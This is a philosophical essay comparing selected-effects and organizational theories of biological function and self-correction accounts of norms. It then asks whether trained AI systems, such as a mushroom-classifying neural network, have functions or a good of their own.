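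Moosavi thinks Foot and Thompson are wrong to take the standard from the species, because it leads them to misjudge individuals that survive in a way unusual for their kind. Burelli's polar bear with the extra sweat glands seems to be such an individual. Polar bears don't have such glands, so the bear apparently counts as defective even at the equator, where the glands keep it alive. Moosavi would instead base the standard on facts about the individual animal, including what would happen to it in different circumstances. By that standard, the glands can be good for this bear even though no bear before it had them.

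## Whether present self-maintenance gives a stronger norm than history

The polar bear's extra sweat glands keep it alive at the equator, and we can explain how without mentioning its ancestors. Some philosophers think a theory of functions should start from facts like this one, about how a living thing's organization keeps it alive now. Their view is called the organizational account. Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, uses it to defend the neo-Aristotelian idea that functions depend on an organism's flourishing. Supporters of the account also object to the selected-effects theory because, they argue, a standard fixed by dead ancestors makes no difference to a living animal and so can't be a norm for it.

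### Two hearts that stop together

Suppose Ann has an ordinary heart, and an exact double of her forms by chance, as in Millikan's thought experiment. The same electrical fault then makes both hearts quiver instead of pumping. Both women collapse, and the same shock from a defibrillator would save either of them. On the selected-effects theory, only Ann's heart is malfunctioning, because only hers descends from hearts that were selected for pumping.

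Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, conclude that selected-effects functions are epiphenomenal: they have no effects. They expect the reply that natural selection is a cause and that scientists often appeal to causes in the distant past. They accept that selection helped to build Ann's heart, but argue that if having a function consists in having a certain history, then the function adds nothing to what the heart can do once it exists.

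This is true, but a standard can be real without affecting the things it applies to. Whether today's winner has broken a school's 100 metres record depends on the time set in 1985, even if nobody at the race has heard of it. Selected-effects theorists can say the same about hearts, provided they claim only that functional norms are descriptive. The objection is more serious for anyone who thinks the norm explains why a stopped heart is bad for Ann, since her double is just as badly off.

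Christensen and Bickhard also argue that the selected-effects theory is inconsistent. They say that selection can favour a mutation only if the mutation does something useful, and that whatever is useful is good in some way. Selection would then presuppose norms, so it could not be their original source. But selection requires only that some things leave more copies than others. The t-haplotype, for example, spreads without being useful to the mice that carry it.

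Defenders of the self-maintenance account have a stronger point about how much a failure matters. A monkey whose heart stops will die. A slightly shortsighted monkey may find less fruit and misread its companions, or it may get by well by relying more on its hearing. On the selected-effects theory, the first monkey's heart and the second monkey's eyes both malfunction, and the theory doesn't rank one failure above the other. Even if we knew how strongly selection had favoured good eyesight, we still wouldn't know how much poor eyesight harms this monkey. A selected-effects theorist can reply that whether a trait malfunctions is a separate question from how serious the malfunction is.

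### Rocks, flames and cells

Christensen and Bickhard base norms on what they call autonomous systems, which help to create the conditions they need to exist. A cell, for example, has to keep taking in energy and using it to repair itself. If we cut a cell at an arbitrary point, these processes usually stop and it breaks down into its chemical ingredients. By contrast, a rock that formed when magma cooled stays solid without doing anything, and if we split it we get two smaller rocks.

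The processes that keep an animal alive also depend on one another. The heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, including the heart's own. The cells power the muscles, which the animal uses to find food. On this account, a process serves a function if it helps keep the whole system going. We can then rank failures by how many other processes depend on the one that has failed.

The account also works well for parts that do several things. Passengers on long flights sometimes get blood clots in their legs, partly because they sit still and leg movement normally helps blood circulate. Christensen and Bickhard think that selected-effects theorists will find it hard to say whether pumping blood is a function of the calf muscles. On their own account, it can be one because the muscles contribute to circulation, whether or not selection ever favoured them for it.

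For Christensen and Bickhard, the basic failure when a heart stops is that the body's cells need blood and aren't getting it. Ann and her double therefore suffer the same failure.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turn this approach into an explicit definition. One of their examples is a candle flame, which keeps burning partly because of its own effects. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen. They call this kind of circular dependence "closure" and think it is enough to create a norm, because the flame "must" behave in a certain way or go out. But they deny that the parts of a flame have functions, since they all contribute to the flame in the same way.

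A cell makes parts that help maintain it in different ways. Its membrane helps keep the chemicals inside at suitable concentrations, while its DNA is a template for making proteins, which soon decay and need replacing. Mossio and colleagues conclude that a part has a function if it meets three conditions. The part must help maintain the system's organisation, that organisation must produce and maintain the part, and the system must make several distinct parts that contribute differently. Hearts meet all three conditions. Oxygen is useful to us but has no function, because our bodies don't make it.

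This definition revives Wright's idea that a thing with a function is there because of what it does. If Ann's heart had not been pumping, she would have died and her heart would have decayed. This explains why her heart is still there without going back further than her own lifetime.

But the definition covers some effects that philosophers usually regard as accidents. Mossio and colleagues allow that noses have the "secondary function" of holding up glasses, and that the sound of the heartbeat may have one too, since doctors use it to keep people alive. Garson argues in *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) that organizational accounts attribute functions too liberally, and that three attempts to avoid this fail.

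### Norms that need a corrector

Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, agrees that a norm has to make a difference. Specifically, he thinks a norm exists only where something tends to correct departures from it. In his example, Larry's daffodils grow in rows. Squirrels sometimes move the bulbs, and Larry pulls up any daffodil that grows out of line. That is enough for a norm, even if Larry has never noticed that he does this.

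A process that maintains a pattern sets a norm only if it responds specifically to departures from that pattern. Suppose that cars in Seattle rarely last ten years because the rain rusts them. The rain falls on new cars as well as old ones, so there is no norm that cars in Seattle should be less than ten years old.

The correction must also still be available. Bauer imagines a man who still lays his coat over puddles for women to cross. People once criticised men who failed to do this, but they no longer do, so the norm that gave him the habit no longer exists. Bauer calls a standard that rests on merely historical correction an "ersatz norm", or imitation norm. If we moved the invented herd of zebras to an island without flies, and blurred stripes were no longer a disadvantage there, deterring flies would be an ersatz norm.

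Some selection is still going on, however, and Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, counts natural selection as a corrector for as long as it acts against departures. Even then, he thinks the norm applies mainly to the population and only derivatively to individuals. He finds clearer norms for individuals in body temperature. When people get too hot, they sweat, which cools them down. Bauer holds that a high temperature is incorrect because the body tends to correct it, not because it is harmful. The harm explains only why bodies have ways of correcting it.

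Norms of this kind can conflict with what is good for someone. When people lose a lot of weight, they often become hungrier and use less energy, so they tend to regain it. By Bauer's test their old weight would be the norm, even if it was damaging their health. He could accept this, because he doesn't treat even survival as a literal norm. He says a flatworm that strays into the open is in an incorrect state because its light-sensing cells will send it back under cover. The risk of being eaten explains only why flatworms react to light this way.

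Bauer also thinks a theory may correctly identify the functions of traits even if the norms that go with them are only a useful way of speaking. So if he is right that norms need correctors, his verdict on merely historical correction counts against calling the resulting standards "norms", but it doesn't refute the selected-effects theory of functions.

### Quality control inside cells

Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, uses correction to define functions as well as norms. He begins with the difficulty of describing what selection favoured. Suppose some mice have evolved to hear the noise that hawks, their main predator, make at a certain pitch. A mutation then makes some hawks almost silent at that pitch, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. The mouse's hearing is malfunctioning if selection favoured it for detecting hawks, but not if selection favoured it for detecting predators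 that are noisy at that pitch. Winning argues that both descriptions fit the history equally well.

Winning proposes that the standard is set by what the system itself treats as proper functioning, which doesn't require the system to think. He imagines a factory in which some robots do the work and others patrol, sending any worker that fails at its task to be repaired or scrapped. He thinks this selective response is enough to set a standard for the workers, even if the factory came together by chance.

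Cells contain something similar. Proteins have to fold into the right shape to work, and when too many are misfolded, sensor proteins set off a response. The cell may make more of the molecules that help proteins fold, produce new proteins more slowly, or stop preparing to divide. If the problem is bad enough, the cell destroys itself.

Winning says that norms of this kind apply as soon as the monitoring begins. The cells of Ann's double would start correcting their mistakes immediately, so parts of her could malfunction even though she has no ancestors. His norms also avoid the complaint about causes, because departing from the standard has effects that would not otherwise occur.

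Hearts are harder to fit into this account. Winning admits that no single mechanism checks whether the heart as a whole is working. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, helps adjust the heart rate but can't detect a cardiac arrest. He suggests that the responses of thousands of proteins add up to a standard for the heart, but he acknowledges that biologists don't yet know enough to say how. It is therefore unclear whether that standard would be pumping blood. When a baby is born with a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart, each heart cell may still be passing its own checks.

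A body can also "correct" parts that are working well. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys healthy cells that make insulin. If the immune response sets the standard for those cells, they were malfunctioning. Winning could reply that the body's other responses count too, but he would then have to say which responses take precedence without appealing to what is good for the patient. He accepts that an outside observer might think a system's own standard is not the best one for it.

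### Whether it is good to persist

A process that helps a system persist isn't necessarily good, whether or not it involves correction. Christensen and Bickhard point out that a system's survival makes a difference to the system and to the world. But causes make a difference whether or not anything good comes of them. When Mossio and colleagues say that a flame must behave in a certain way or go out, they state a condition for its persistence. Likewise, a dictator must pay the army to stay in power, but it doesn't follow that staying in power would be good.

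When a draught blows out a candle, few people would think that anything bad has happened to the flame. Mossio and colleagues can say that a flame is too simple to have functions, but it isn't clear how more complexity would turn persistence into a good. They describe a set of molecules, all of one kind, that help to make more molecules of that kind. On their account, these molecules have no functions, but if some of them start producing a second kind, which forms a membrane and keeps raw materials at a suitable concentration inside, then both kinds have functions. It is sensible to start talking about parts with different jobs at this point. But if it wasn't good for the set to persist before it had a membrane, it is hard to see why it should be good afterwards.

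In a passage from 1890 that Bauer quotes, William James criticised people who write as if survival were an absolute end that exists in the physical world. James thought that an animal's reactions are useful or harmful only if some intelligence, either the animal's own or an onlooker's, takes an interest in its survival. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, similarly argues that Peter McLaughlin's version of the organizational account rests on the value judgement that persistence is the only good and the only goal of biological systems. If so, the value comes from that judgement and not from self-maintenance alone.

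A defender could say that staying alive is good for any living thing in at least one respect, and this is plausible for many animals. But a hen in a cramped cage, safe from foxes, may outlive one that ranges freely, and we can't tell which hen has the better life from how long each one lives.

The link between function and an animal's own good is even weaker for reproduction. Producing sperm does nothing to keep a male alive, and Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function in relation to the individual animal. They suggest that these organs instead help maintain a larger system that includes successive generations. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, develop the account for functions that extend across generations. But if the larger system includes a lineage of redback spiders, the male's somersault can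 have the function of helping maintain that system, even though the somersault kills him. The organizational account then separates function from the animal's own good, just as the selected-effects theory does.

Holt raises a similar problem inside the body, arguing that Mossio and colleagues' account can't give a function to the traits by which cells destroy themselves. She would revise the account so that a part can also function for the good of a larger system that contains the cell, or of other systems of the same type.

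### The function of a heart that has stopped

Selected-effects theorists reply that accounts based on the present struggle to explain how a failing part keeps its function. Ann's heart is no longer helping to keep her alive, so it fails the first of Mossio and colleagues' conditions. If a heart must itself meet that condition to have a function, Ann's has none and so can't malfunction. Mossio and colleagues describe a malfunctioning part as one that meets the other two conditions but not the first. But a healthy earlobe may also fit that description, because the body produces and maintains it although it seems to do nothing to keep anyone alive.

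Mossio and colleagues can distinguish Ann's heart from her earlobes because they define functions for types of trait. Hearts help to maintain bodies like Ann's, and earlobes don't. This gives the right answer, but the standard for Ann's heart now comes from other hearts and not from what is happening in her own body. They also need to explain what makes her heart one of that type. If the explanation is descent, the account depends on history again. If it is what such organs typically do, they face the problem of the disease that blinds nearly every member of a species. They could appeal instead to what Ann's own heart did last week, but that is history too, and it wouldn't help with a heart that has never worked.

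Christensen and Bickhard avoid the difficulty by locating the failure in the body's unmet need for blood. But a gunshot wound can also leave that need unmet while the heart does everything it should. To say the heart is at fault, we have to know what the heart was supposed to contribute. Christensen and Bickhard set aside the question of what it is for a part to have a function, and think the part's history may be part of the answer. They thereby concede to selected-effects theorists much of what those theorists wanted to explain.

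Davies, who prefers systemic functions, challenges how historical accounts treat malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, agrees that these accounts need adjusting and proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind. By contrast, Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, offer an organizational account of malfunction focused on adaptive regulation, roughly a living system's ability to adjust its own workings when conditions change.

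Any account that relies on a system's own responses has to deal with cases where the responding part is what fails. Many cancers develop after cells lose working p53, a protein that normally stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them destroy themselves. On Winning's view, p53 is part of what sets the standard for the rest of the cell. Once it stops working, the cell may tolerate damage it would once have corrected, and unless something else monitors p53, there is no standard by which p53 itself has failed. A selected-effects theorist can say that it has failed, because earlier copies of p53 spread partly by stopping damaged cells, and this one can't.

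## Artifacts, trained AI systems and a good of their own

Unlike a cell, a kitchen knife or a phone's software doesn't keep itself going. If such things have functions, these probably come from their history or from the people who make and use them. AI systems may seem especially good candidates for selected functions, because engineers train them rather than build their inner workings piece by piece, and training seems to keep whatever works.

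Suppose a company trains a neural network to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones in photographs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. After training, one part of this network responds to white gills, which several deadly mushrooms have. Someone might argue from the history of this part to the welfare of the whole network:

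1. The part exists because responding to white gills reduced mistakes during training.
2. So detecting white gills is its selected function.
3. So there is a standard that it can fail, for instance by missing the gills of a death cap.
4. Meeting this standard is good for the network.
5. So the network has a good of its own.

The step from the standard to the good is the most doubtful, but it also isn't obvious that the part has a selected function, because training may not be a kind of selection.

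### Functions that come from a maker

Like the caddis fly's case, an artifact can have a derived function without a selection history of its own. Millikan thinks human purposes, and the things people make to carry them out, get their functions this way, and she explains how such functions can be new. A mechanism in a chameleon's skin has the general function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on, so when the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism's function is to turn the skin brown. A honeybee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before, because nectar has never lain in exactly that direction. The dance still has the function of sending other bees that way, because the mechanism that produces dances has the general function of sending bees to nectar.

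Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the conditions more exactly. A product has a derived function if its producer has that function too, performs it by first making the product, and made this product in roughly the normal way. The product itself doesn't have to have been selected over alternatives. So the first corkscrew could have the function of removing corks, even if it broke the first time someone used it.

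We can extend this account to the mushroom network, though this is an inference. The company's purpose gives the training procedure the general job of producing parts that help sort whatever pictures it receives. When it receives pictures of mushrooms, it produces a gill detector, which gets its function from that job.

According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because the engineers don't know that a network contains, for example, a gill detector. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but the plates still served the builders' purpose. Similarly, the paper holds, a part of a network has a function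 if it contributes to whatever people design, deploy or use the network to do.

The paper calls these "deployment functions" and recommends them over selected-effects functions for explaining what AI systems represent. Researchers who look inside a network usually want to know how its parts contribute to its present uses, which may differ from what training rewarded. Because deployment functions don't depend on training history, they could supply a standard for the gill detector even if training isn't a form of selection.

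### Whether training is selection

Garson's generalized theory would let a part get a function from its own history, without a maker's purpose. He thinks selected-effects theorists were wrong to require copying, because things can also be selected by outlasting their rivals. Neurons don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of their size, shape or connections. A baby may learn that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a quiet cry does, and come to use the piercing cry more often. For Garson, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to outreproduce or outlast others in a population, so the function of the piercing cry is to attract the father's attention.

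The hard rocks on a beach also outlast the soft ones. Garson first replied that such rocks don't affect one another, but Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile wear each other down when waves hit them. Garson then required each member of a population to affect many of the others. Critics described rocks that meet this requirement because they crash into one another as they roll down a mountain or turn in a tumbling machine. He now requires the members to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Animals at a small pool meet this condition, since each one's drinking leaves less water for the rest. A hard rock may grind down a soft one, but it doesn't use up anything the soft rock needs.

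Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, doesn't obviously involve rivals either. The network's weights start at random values. The training program gives the network some examples, measures its error, and calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that should reduce the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Suppose one weight is 0.50, and the error would rise at a rate of 0.8 per unit increase in that weight. If the program lowers the weight by 0.1 times this rate, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.42.

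Nothing here corresponds to the plain zebras in the invented herd, because no network with a weight of 0.50 competes with one whose weight is 0.42. The program also makes each version from the one before, whether or not the earlier version did well, so it doesn't copy a version because of its success. Gradient descent on a single network therefore doesn't seem to meet Millikan's conditions for a function based on the network's own selection history. A program that changed the weights at random and kept only the changes that reduced the error would be more like the baby trying out cries.

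Some authors nevertheless describe gradient descent as selection. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) says that we can see very large networks trained this way as going through variation and selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training as selection because the random starting weights provide variation and training stabilises the combinations that work best. It adds that this selection is highly directed, because the procedure minimises a measure of error.

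A process can be directed and still be selection, as dog breeding is. Garson's theory also requires that some parts outlast others by using a common resource, and such parts are hard to find in a trained network. Ordinary training changes the values of the weights but doesn't remove any. One could say that parts of the network compete to reduce the same error. Once one part detects white gills, a second gill detector would remove little further error, so training does less to develop one. But it is a stretch to call the remaining error a resource. The case for selection is stronger when engineers prune a network by deleting the weights that contribute least, because some weights then outlast others.

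Engineers also choose between whole networks. Suppose the company trains twenty networks from different starting weights, tests them, keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes, and copies it onto a million phones. These copies seem to meet Millikan's conditions. The original sorted mushrooms well because of certain features the other networks lacked, and this helps to explain why the copies exist. On Garson's theory, even the original might have functions, because it competed with nineteen others for a single place and was kept. However, Roloff thinks functions based on persistence require several rounds of selection, and the company chose only once. Neander's definition covers only the parts of organisms, so it gives no functions to any of these networks.

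Choosing between networks also gives functions to fewer features than expected. If all twenty networks detect white gills, detecting them didn't help the chosen network beat the others, just as having four legs didn't help striped zebras replace plain ones. The gill detector's function would then have to come from training or from the company's purposes.

On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's broader account, learning from feedback can determine what counts as success for a system. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers how this account might apply to language models. Engineers first train these models to predict the next word in a text, then often train them further using scores from a second model, which stands in for human reviewers. Both kinds of training seem to determine which dispositions persist, which is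 what Shea's account requires.

Different stages of training can set different standards, and so can the system's eventual use. Suppose many web pages repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A model that repeats it may be predicting text well but answering a factual question badly. A theorist of functions can accept this. Garson accepts that functions can conflict, and thinks that learning can give the brain's reward system the function of pursuing cocaine even at the expense of food. But if meeting a standard is good for the system, repeating the myth is both good and bad for the model, and we can't tell from its history which matters more.

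Philosophers who apply selected functions to neural networks have mostly wanted to explain what the networks represent. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, for example, Mallory uses Millikan's approach to argue that word embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to stand for words, represent facts about the contexts in which words appear. An embedding for "mushroom" could then be inaccurate, but it wouldn't follow that the inaccuracy was bad for the embedding or the program.

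### Whose standard it is

Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, rejects the view that the only norms involved when an artifact fails apply to people. On that view, when the mushroom network misses a death cap, we might say that the engineers ought to have trained it better, or that its users ought not to have trusted it. Vaesen's opponents include Jonathan Dancy, who thinks "a knife ought to be sharp" is a normative claim only if it favours some action, for instance by giving an engineer a reason to make sharp knives.

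Vaesen first distinguishes standards from predictions. Someone who says that a pen ought to release ink is judging it by its function, whereas someone who says that it ought to fall when dropped is only predicting what it will do. Nobody would call it a bad pen if it floated. The judgement can conflict with the prediction, since a driver who has left the headlights on may expect the car not to start but still think that it ought to.

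We can't always treat these judgements as criticism of the maker either. An old car that no longer starts is malfunctioning, even if its manufacturer did everything anyone could reasonably ask. So there seems to be a standard for the car itself. That standard may still depend on people, since people want cars that start.

Vaesen explains standards for artifacts as conditionals, such as that if a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to produce 11 when someone enters 7 and 4. This sets a requirement for being an adder, but it doesn't show that being an adder is good for the machine. If the same machine is to count as a random number generator, it ought not to produce 11 every time. Vaesen thinks philosophers can postpone asking whether these standards are genuinely normative, because the idea of such standards is useful for understanding engineering either way.

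De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, ties the standard more closely to people. In his view, artifacts have functions only because of their designers' intentions, justified beliefs and communication with others, or because a new use has become standard. He imagines a car that takes its owner to work and also sends a child to sleep with its monotonous sound. If the car won't start one morning, the owner can insist that it ought to, because competent engineers designed it for transport and buyers are entitled to rely on them. If the child stays awake, the owner can also say that the car ought to have sent the child to sleep, but this claim has much less force because it rests only on past experience.

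Vaesen and De Ridder can both be right, since a standard that applies to a car can exist because of what people intend. But if De Ridder is right, an artifact's function can change while the artifact stays the same. Suppose the company withdraws the mushroom network because it is unreliable, and artists start using it for its funny mistakes. If this became its standard use, making funny mistakes could become its function, but it would be odd if making them also became good for the network.

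### From ends to interests

The functional norms that Millikan and Neander describe don't support the claim that meeting a standard is good for the network. John Basl and Ronald Sandler try to supply the missing connection. They began with living things that feel nothing, such as plants and fungi. Pouring acid on a fungus seems bad for the fungus, even if nobody cares about it. Since a fungus has no feelings or desires, something else must explain why. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, discusses the explanation that Basl developed, which goes roughly like this:

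1. Selection favoured the ancestors of this fungus for producing spores.
2. So producing spores is one of the fungus's ends.
3. Whatever promotes a thing's ends is good for it.
4. So whatever helps the fungus to produce spores is good for it.

Millikan might accept the move from selection to ends, since she allows that proper functions may be what purposes really are. But the claim that promoting a thing's ends is good for it adds a value that her theory doesn't contain. Basl finds this claim intuitive. He also thinks his account explains why the good belongs to the fungus and doesn't depend on human interests, because the ends are the fungus's own.

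Basl requires selection to have acted on whole organisms, so that we don't confuse the ends of a part with the ends of the whole. If we apply this restriction to AI, the function of the gill detector isn't enough to give the network an end. The company's choice among twenty networks is a better candidate for giving it one, because the company chose a whole network for sorting mushrooms correctly. Sorting them correctly would then be good for that network's copies, and perhaps for the network itself.

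Basl and Sandler argue that a thing can have a good of its own even if people designed it. Biologists can now engineer bacteria, and withholding nutrients from an engineered bacterium seems just as bad for it as for any other. People also choose the parts of knives and thermostats for their effects, so Basl and Sandler conclude that these artifacts have a good of their own too, although Basl thinks this good generally has no moral importance.

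The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor had argued that machines have no good of their own because their goals derive from ours. Basl and Sandler reply that farmers breed sheep for human use, yet breaking a sheep's legs is bad for the sheep. Parents can influence what their children want, but the children's goals are still their own. These examples show that a thing's good can be its own even if someone else shaped the thing for a purpose. But sheep can suffer and children can want things, so neither example shows that selection is enough to give a good to something that can't suffer or want anything.

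Engineered bacteria and crops are closer to machines in this respect, but they are alive. Basl and Sandler answer that we would need to explain why being alive matters. The usual explanation is that living things have parts organised towards ends, but Basl and Sandler think machines do too. Their answer is effective against people who already believe that selected ends explain what is good for a bacterium. Others may doubt that anything is good for a bacterium, or think that something else explains what is.

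Moosavi objects to both of Basl's moves. She doesn't think the right kind of causal history is enough to give a thing ends, and uses Bedau's crystals as a counterexample. She also points out that the thing with an end may not be the thing that benefits. An exercise routine can have the purpose of making someone fitter, but the person benefits from this, not the routine. Similarly, when the network correctly identifies a death cap, the obvious beneficiary is the person who was about to eat it.

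Manufacturers choose fuse designs that melt when the current gets too strong, so by Basl's reasoning melting at the right moment is one of a fuse's ends, and whatever helps it melt then is good for it. But it is more natural to say that melting is good for the people whose house would otherwise catch fire. By the same reasoning, if the company had chosen the network that most reliably deleted itself at the end of a free trial, deleting itself would be good for the network.

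Basl could say that these things are good for the fuse and the network in one respect, as Nguyen might say of the male redback's somersault. But we have some idea of what is good for the spider apart from what selection favoured, so the claim that being eaten benefits him is at least informative and surprising. We have no such independent idea of what is good for the fuse, so "good for the fuse" seems to mean only "helps it to do what people chose it to do".

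Basl and Sandler also defend their account by saying that they know of no better explanation of how things can be good or bad for a tree or a fungus. They are prepared to accept some strange consequences of it. If a flower came together by chance, nothing would be good for it, even if it were exactly like an ordinary flower. The same should be true of software. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the mushroom network, the two programs would behave identically, but only the trained one could have a good of its own.

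The strength of this argument depends on how sure we are that things can be good or bad for a tree. Some philosophers, such as Peter Singer, think that only beings with feelings have interests, so for them there are no tree interests to explain. Someone who is sure that trees have interests may have a reason to look for an explanation. But few people start out equally sure about mushroom-sorting software, so the case for its having interests depends almost entirely on extending the explanation from trees.

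Moosavi traces the problem to the assumption that functions consist in purely descriptive facts. She prefers a version of the argument without this assumption, which she thinks can avoid giving interests to artifacts. If functions involve a real good from the start, getting from function to good is much easier. But then we can't show that the gill detector has a function of that kind just by describing how the company trained and chose the network. The five-step argument seems to need a descriptive notion of function in its second step and an evaluative one in its fourth.

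An AI system could still have a good of its own if it could suffer, since suffering would be bad for it whatever its history. Selected functions might also matter indirectly. If teleosemantics is correct and training gives some systems representations, some of these might amount to desires, and some philosophers think it is good for a being to get what it wants. But that good would come from the system's desires, which might not match the purpose for which people chose it.
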